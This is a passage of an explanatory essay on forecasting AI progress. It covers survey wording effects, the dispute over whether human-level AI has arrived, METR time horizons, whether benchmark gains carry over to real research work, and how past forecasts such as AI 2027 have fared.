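Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that the word "occupations" may bring physical work to mind, or that people may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had also just considered four jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

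The jobs they named are evidence that physical work is not the main explanation. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

The forecast also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put machines that surpass people at every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

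A small change to the threshold can also change a forecast a lot. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it would be able to do 99%.

All these dates are now historical. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. The surveys remain useful as experiments on wording, because randomly assigned groups answered different versions of the questions at the same time.

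### Has human-level AI already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded that it does. The four academics from the University of California San Diego sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in a summary for the university. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, the second includes medal-winning olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that leading language models had passed the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

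They reject several other common requirements for AGI. They argue that it need not know everything, because no person does. Models sometimes present false information as fact, but this doesn't disqualify them, because people have false memories and biases too. A system also doesn't need a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

This argument holds machines to the standard people apply to one another, which seems fair. But passing a hard exam is much weaker evidence of untested abilities for a jagged system, which is strong at some tasks and weak at others, than for a person, because human abilities tend to be correlated.

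Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that the claim mistakes benchmark scores for intelligence and holds only if AGI is redefined. They say AGI originally required reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. They cite a comparison in which models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, the people tended to hold back, while the models answered confidently.

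Some of their evidence is already dated. They discounted AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly fast recombination of known techniques, and they wrote that models struggle with long tasks. Since then, OpenAI has presented an AI-generated proof for Navier–Stokes, and recent models have reportedly reached a time horizon of a working week. GPT-6 Astra has also done well in unfamiliar settings, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Their point about misplaced confidence doesn't depend on the dated examples, and a high puzzle score doesn't refute it.

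*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does. Someone who rejects that theory could accept every test result and still deny that the models are intelligent. A forecaster can mostly set this objection aside, because a forecast of what AI will do doesn't depend on whether it thinks. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) instead objects to the question, because the answer is both yes and no if human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of abilities.

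The dispute reached a wider audience when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition or a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called the model meaningful progress but did not claim it was AGI.

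Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Such failures would lower Astra's score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. They would matter much less to Chen and colleagues, who don't expect any mind to be good at everything, so Walsh and Chen could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI.

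Others use different criteria. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, judges a system by how efficiently it learns, and thinks a truly intelligent one would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster.

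*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into families and applies them to the strong claim that AGI has arrived. The claim fails for the systems tested in 2025 if the standard is a well-educated adult, because that standard requires them to match people across the whole range of abilities.

### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. Musser writes that people used to redraw the boundary after each advance, such as victory at chess or Go, so that machines still fell short, and that leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think companies have weakened the definition of AGI, partly for commercial reasons. Agüera y Arcas thinks it has become stricter, since many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant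 marketing term".

Changing the definition of human-level AI can be reasonable. People once expected that a machine able to play grandmaster chess would be intelligent in other ways too. Deep Blue showed that it need not be, which was a good reason to drop chess as a test. A revision is harder to defend when the only reason for it is that a machine passed the old test.

One safeguard is to set the test in advance. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to Nature, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. People can still dispute the choice of tasks, but nobody can change it after seeing the results.

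The word "superintelligence" has also become harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is when it appears in a federal document.

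### Which ability appears at which height?

Even a forecaster with a clear threshold has to work out where it falls on the trend line. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain the difficulty in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book on AI risk. They accept that extending a steady straight line for another year or two often works. But people usually want to know what AI will be able to do at a given point on the line, and they can't work that out from the line alone.

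One example is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to pretraining loss. Even if perplexity follows a perfectly straight trend, nobody can tell how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess until developers build and test it.

Forecasters can partly answer this question by marking where specific tasks fall on the trend line. METR's time horizon is already expressed in tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts benchmarks and models on the same scale, so a forecaster can calculate when the trend will reach a given benchmark.

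Suppose GPT-5 scored 25% on a benchmark on which human experts score 90%. With a slope of 1 in the index's formula, the benchmark's difficulty is 1.1 units above GPT-5's capability. At the earlier estimate of 0.55 units of progress a year, leading models would score 50% after two years and match the experts after six. If the slope were 2, they would reach those scores after one year and three years. Both the human score and the slope have to come from data, and an error in either changes the projected date.

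Forecasts of benchmark scores can be accurate. The median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was within a percentage point of the result. But this kind of forecasting requires that some models already score above zero. If they all fail every question, a forecaster knows that the ability is beyond current models but not how far beyond. The benchmark must also represent the ability people care about, and no existing benchmark has an agreed score at which a system could run a large company.

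### Above the human range

METR bases a task's length on the people who complete it, so a task that nobody can complete has no measured length. Tasks too long for one person would cause problems sooner. A 40-year working life is about 80,000 hours, or 11 doublings above a 40-hour horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend would reach that length in early 2030. METR would have to estimate the length of any longer task from the work of teams.

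Percentiles also have an upper limit. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the best person in their sample, but noted that the error margin on a maximum is difficult to estimate. They also warned that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. If a system outperforms all 1,000 people in a random sample, statisticians can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the population would do better. In a country with 100 million adults, that could still be 300,000 people. Comparing the system with recognised experts is a better test of superhuman ability, but only in fields where people agree on who the best experts are.

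At the highest level, Morris and colleagues allow for abilities that people don't have, such as communicating with animals, so there would be no human score for comparison.

Researchers can still compare speed and cost on tasks that people can do. They can also set unsolved problems whose answers people can check, such as Navier–Stokes. A correct proof would show that a system had done something mathematicians had not, though the decades they have spent on the problem are only a minimum for how long people would need. This method is much less useful for business strategies or diplomatic plans, because people may not be able to tell an excellent one from a good one for years.

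Systems can also compete against one another, as chess programs do now that no person can beat them. Elo ratings from such contests can keep rising even when the systems are far better than the best human player. The ratings show which system is stronger at that contest, but a forecaster could not extrapolate them to predict what the next system would be able to do at other tasks.

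## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That follows only if abilities measured on tests carry over to ordinary jobs. Agents might manage much shorter tasks at work than on a test but improve just as fast, which would delay the forecast dates by a fixed amount. They might also improve more slowly at work, in which case the gap would keep widening. There is fairly strong evidence that agents start from a lower level at work, but the evidence on how fast they improve there is mixed.

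### What makes a test task easier

A test designer has to write instructions that a model can follow without asking questions, along with a rule for scoring the answer. Real requests are often vaguer. A manager who asks for a faster website may not have decided how fast it needs to be, or which features to give up for speed. Finding that out is part of the job, but METR's self-contained tasks mostly don't require it.

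Automatic scoring also misses some flaws. Code can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard for the next programmer to change. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents changed software projects without seeing the tests that would score them. METR ran the tests, then applied a stricter standard by reviewing one random attempt at each task by hand and judging whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work.

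Developers rely on quick checks in reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the work that is easiest to turn into test questions. A LessWrong post, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, speculates that agents do best on METR's tasks when the tasks resemble their training data or are "hill climbable". On a hill-climbable task, an agent can try something, measure the result and improve it step by step, whereas few employees get a score after every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's results fit this speculation, since a few problems about optimising a program added several hours to its measured time horizon.

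### Tasks that call for judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

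Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The newer rating could still be consistent with the verdict that no design was useful if the bar is basic competence, because a research group needs only designs that are better than its own ideas.

Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and METR is cautious about the trend. Faisal notes that there are few judgement tasks and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

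*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so it was just over a third of the way from guessing to human performance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way. The benchmark also can't show that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because every disagreement with them counts as a mistake.

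### What OpenAI's agents do for its researchers

OpenAI has studied how agents perform on work from its own researchers. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up with the same main title, published on 18 November, estimated that agents finished without intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives the 46% figure.

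The two descriptions are compatible because an intern has a supervisor. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An average of 46% is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will manage a particular job.

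Nobody timed people doing these tasks. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Research acceleration*, a member of the team explains that OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July. It excluded those with an uncertain outcome, which can change the success rate a lot. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The November estimates presumably have similar weaknesses.

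Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so agents probably succeed more often on delegated tasks than they would on a random sample of research. In the September report, for instance, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, and tasks of the same length may have become harder too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 72% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March were routine, and that agents finished 30% of those and 5% of the difficult ones, for an overall success rate of 23%. By autumn, only 40% of the tasks were routine, and agents finished 70% of those and 30% of the difficult ones, for an overall rate of 46%. If researchers had kept delegating the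 March mix, the rate would have reached 59%.

### Are the famous charts wrong?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he took from the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

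Naam also estimated that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal also gives nine minutes for Google but an "adjusted" 16 minutes for OpenAI.

Naam's figure for OpenAI is consistent with the company's own 46%. If METR's S-shaped curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at just under three hours, its 50% horizon is a little over two hours, and using 16 minutes instead of 12 hardly changes this. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is a working week, almost 20 times as long.

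Naam's post replies to three objections, one of which is that he may have used the wrong index. He converted the horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of taking them directly from METR's tests. His factor of 33 implies a converted horizon of about six and a half hours. A rough alternative is to start from METR's own measurements. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of about four hours. That is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the gap is smaller without the index, but most of it remains.

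Another objection is that some tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it cannot access, or to make a hopeless idea work. If 15% of requests are like this, even a perfect agent succeeds only 85% of the time. An agent might have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours on possible tasks. With 15% impossible requests included, its 50% horizon would fall to about 22 hours and its 80% horizon to only 24 minutes. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

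This is a good reason to distrust ratios based on 80% success, but it does not explain the 46%. The same agent should finish about 83% of tasks that are possible and take just under three hours. For that rate to fall to 46%, about 45% of the requests would have to be impossible, which seems too many.

Anthropic might also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but its public models don't lead by enough on tests to explain the gap. Five points on the Epoch index correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a 33-fold lead would be about 25 points. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by three points on software engineering. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, and it could be better at using its agents, but it has published less than OpenAI about how they perform at work. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible.

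Another weakness of the comparison is that the two sources may base task length on different people's working time. METR's times come from professionals who are new to a project, and METR's own engineers finished tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as such newcomers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a task it rates at 12 minutes might count as a two-hour task on METR's scale. That could explain much of the gap even if agents do no worse at work than on tests. OpenAI's September report describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take.

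### Mathematics as a test of transfer

Mathematics offers the best evidence that gains on tests can carry over to real work. FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished math problems, and when it appeared, the best model solved about 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao said of the hardest ones, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* reports that little more than a month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, though not necessarily the hardest ones.

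In mathematics, gains on tests carried over to research. The test questions had known answers, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came more than 20 years sooner than AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected for a result of this kind. Ordinary research changed too, and researchers now acknowledge AI's help in many new preprints.

Research mathematics has some of the same advantages as a test, however. A famous problem usually has an exact statement, and a computer can check a formal proof. One success is also enough. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one proof, and the checker can discard the rest. But a researcher who asks an agent to repair a training run needs the repair to work on the first or second try, and may not notice a subtle mistake. An AI system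 can therefore solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades and still have an 80% horizon of minutes in everyday research.

The mathematical results are better evidence about other tasks that people can specify precisely and check easily, such as parts of programming and chip design, than about deciding which research is worth doing, where a wrong choice may take months to discover.

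### Lower level or slower growth?

Naam argues that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work and that they are improving more slowly there. These claims need separate evidence. METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, yet found exponential growth in both. If real research is similar, a forecaster can keep the trend and start it from a lower point. Naam calculated that horizons are 33 times shorter in real work, which is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. The table gives the wait from November 2026 for a horizon of one working year. Its lower row applies Naam's factor, which he calculated at 80% success, to the reported 50% horizon of 40 hours.

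| Horizon in real work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, as on METR's tasks | 20 months (mid-2028) | 41 months (spring 2030) |
| 1.2 hours, or 33 times shorter | 38 months (early 2030) | 77 months (spring 2033) |

Halving the growth rate therefore delays the date by about as much as starting 33 times lower, and the two together delay it by almost five years.

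As evidence of slower growth, Naam cites OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. According to Faisal, the gap Naam describes has roughly tripled since June. But if OpenAI's horizon grew at all in those four months, the forecast it fell behind must have more than tripled, doubling at least every two and a half months. METR's reported trend is slower than that, so some of the widening comes from the steepness of the forecast.

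OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% suggests much faster growth. On a curve with the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6's, that rise takes about two and a half doublings of the horizon. Over seven or eight months, this is one doubling about every three months, slightly faster than METR's trend. The estimate is rough, because a steeper curve would imply slower growth and the mix of tasks has changed. This estimate could be right about the 50% horizon and Naam right about the 80% horizon if agents are learning to do longer tasks faster than they are eliminating occasional failures on short ones.

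A constant share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon by the same factor every month, so it doesn't change the doubling time. Impossible tasks would make growth look too slow only if researchers had started to delegate a larger share of them as they came to trust the agents.

There is hardly any trend to compare for work that calls for judgement. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and METR has only two grades, a year apart. OpenAI could improve the evidence on research tasks by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, so that changes in what its researchers delegate don't affect the trend.

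## How accurate have recent forecasts been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on tests since 2021, as well as AI companies' revenue. Predictions of dramatic effects on work have often given dates that were too early, and most forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet.

If a forecast gives a number, anyone can compare it with the result. If it gives a probability, a common measure is the Brier score:

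Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments use a version that is twice as large.)

### Test results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Four of these were about AI's scores on three benchmarks and its first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

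The Olympiad result, in July 2025, was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Language models improved faster than the forecasters expected. That one misjudgement would have hurt their forecasts on all four questions, so the four failures were not independent.

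People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through X or an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity problems. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny.

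In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and he joined a forecasting panel that August. The table combines results from that panel with three from the 2025 survey.

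| Measure and target date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems), end of 2025 | 1.1 (survey median) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
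| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd's 32% for FrontierMath was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score can stay below 10% for a long time and then climb quickly.

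Almost nobody predicted the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI presented an AI-generated proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, did predict such progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

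### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

In a 14 January 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes.

Cotra later explained that horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a forecast of a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was a better predictor. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 40 hours.

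In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the figure literally, but she was impressed by how many of METR's longest tasks the model could solve. Agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. By 5 March, she expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

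Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for November. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January median would then be about half that, and her March figure about double it.

Given the possible error ErnestScribbler calculated in estimates of how long tasks take humans, a measured horizon of 50 hours could correspond to a true horizon of about 22 to 115 hours. That range includes both of Cotra's forecasts. METR has also changed its tasks since Cotra made those forecasts. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure".

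Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been more accurate. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a 15-point rise corresponds to about three doublings of the time horizon, which would have taken the January record to about 39 hours. Her two forecasts therefore implied different amounts of progress.

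In January, Cotra also described ten tasks, five that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. She scored them as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute video. She could not tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party.

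Four of the five harder tasks were still out of reach, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. The fifth was writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

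### Money and use

The largest error in the 2025 survey was about revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would together have annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it to $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

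Forecasts of AI use were also somewhat low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

Famous predictions of larger effects have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects 11 of the "loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Among the four that failed, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then. The fourth was older: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

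Todd judges company leaders less harshly than the Ledger, which counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. He treats such a prediction as a fairly good guide to what was coming, and finds that one would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. But for an employer deciding whether to hire this year, getting the timing wrong by a factor of three is a serious error.

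### How *AI 2027* has done

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says that it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write the newer scenario, *AI 2027*. That scenario, from April 2025, includes many figures for specific dates that others can check.

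| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in late 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| A lead of three to nine months for the top US company in late 2025 | The lead was two months at most |
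| Annualised revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026 | Anthropic had about $65 billion |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about four months behind on the ECI |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. If something was due two months after the scenario's publication and took six, it moved at a third of the predicted pace. The overall estimate for 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. The average rose to 75% when every prediction had equal weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

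The lowest figure, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply published by the newsletter Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario, and that it had since grown about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower level. A pace of 17% therefore doesn't mean that progress was only 17% as fast as predicted.

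For time horizons, the measured pace of progress depends heavily on the forecast curve used for comparison. The 80% horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the forecasters' published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a corrected curve, the horizon was slightly ahead of schedule.

Outsiders disagreed during 2025 about the scenario's accuracy. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. No model came close to that in 2025. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that events were only about a month behind the scenario. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the SWE-bench result, though it fits the scenario's descriptions of AI agents, which the AI Futures Project also found mostly on schedule.

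The forecasters behind the scenario pushed their dates back during 2025, then moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%. The slowdown that some people had inferred from 2025 did not happen, and METR's time horizons rose past the plateau implied by one fitted S-curve.

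By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the improvement may come from their having dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had failed badly. They said their biggest error was overestimating public concern about AI. The 421 survey respondents had also overestimated it, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when about 0.6% did. In November, METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic put one of the scenario's measures five months ahead of schedule.

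### Do trend lines beat experts?

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favoured these simple methods, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

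The forecasters were too optimistic about two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

A trend line also did well at predicting when AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. The institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well language models forecast real events. The best Brier score by a model had improved by 0.015 in a year, and superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended this trend to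 project a tie in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up. The trend line's prediction was a few months late, and Silver's was wrong by many years. A separate contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily be chance, although four of the professionals beat every individual AI.

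Extending trend lines worked badly for revenue in 2025, when many respondents used a growth rate that turned out to be much too low. Choosing a trend's starting date also takes judgement. When extended from the same record in January 2026, METR's trend since 2019 gave less than half the horizon that its trend since 2023 gave. Forecasters looking a year or two ahead should have a specific reason to depart from the recent trend, but it may not be obvious what that trend is.

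### Which questions, and whose forecasts?

Todd wrote his review after a year of unusually fast progress, when bold forecasters looked good. A reviewer at the end of 2025 would have found progress behind the schedule in *AI 2027* and Cotra too optimistic on almost every benchmark she had forecast for that year. Neither date is the obvious one to use for judging who understands AI best.

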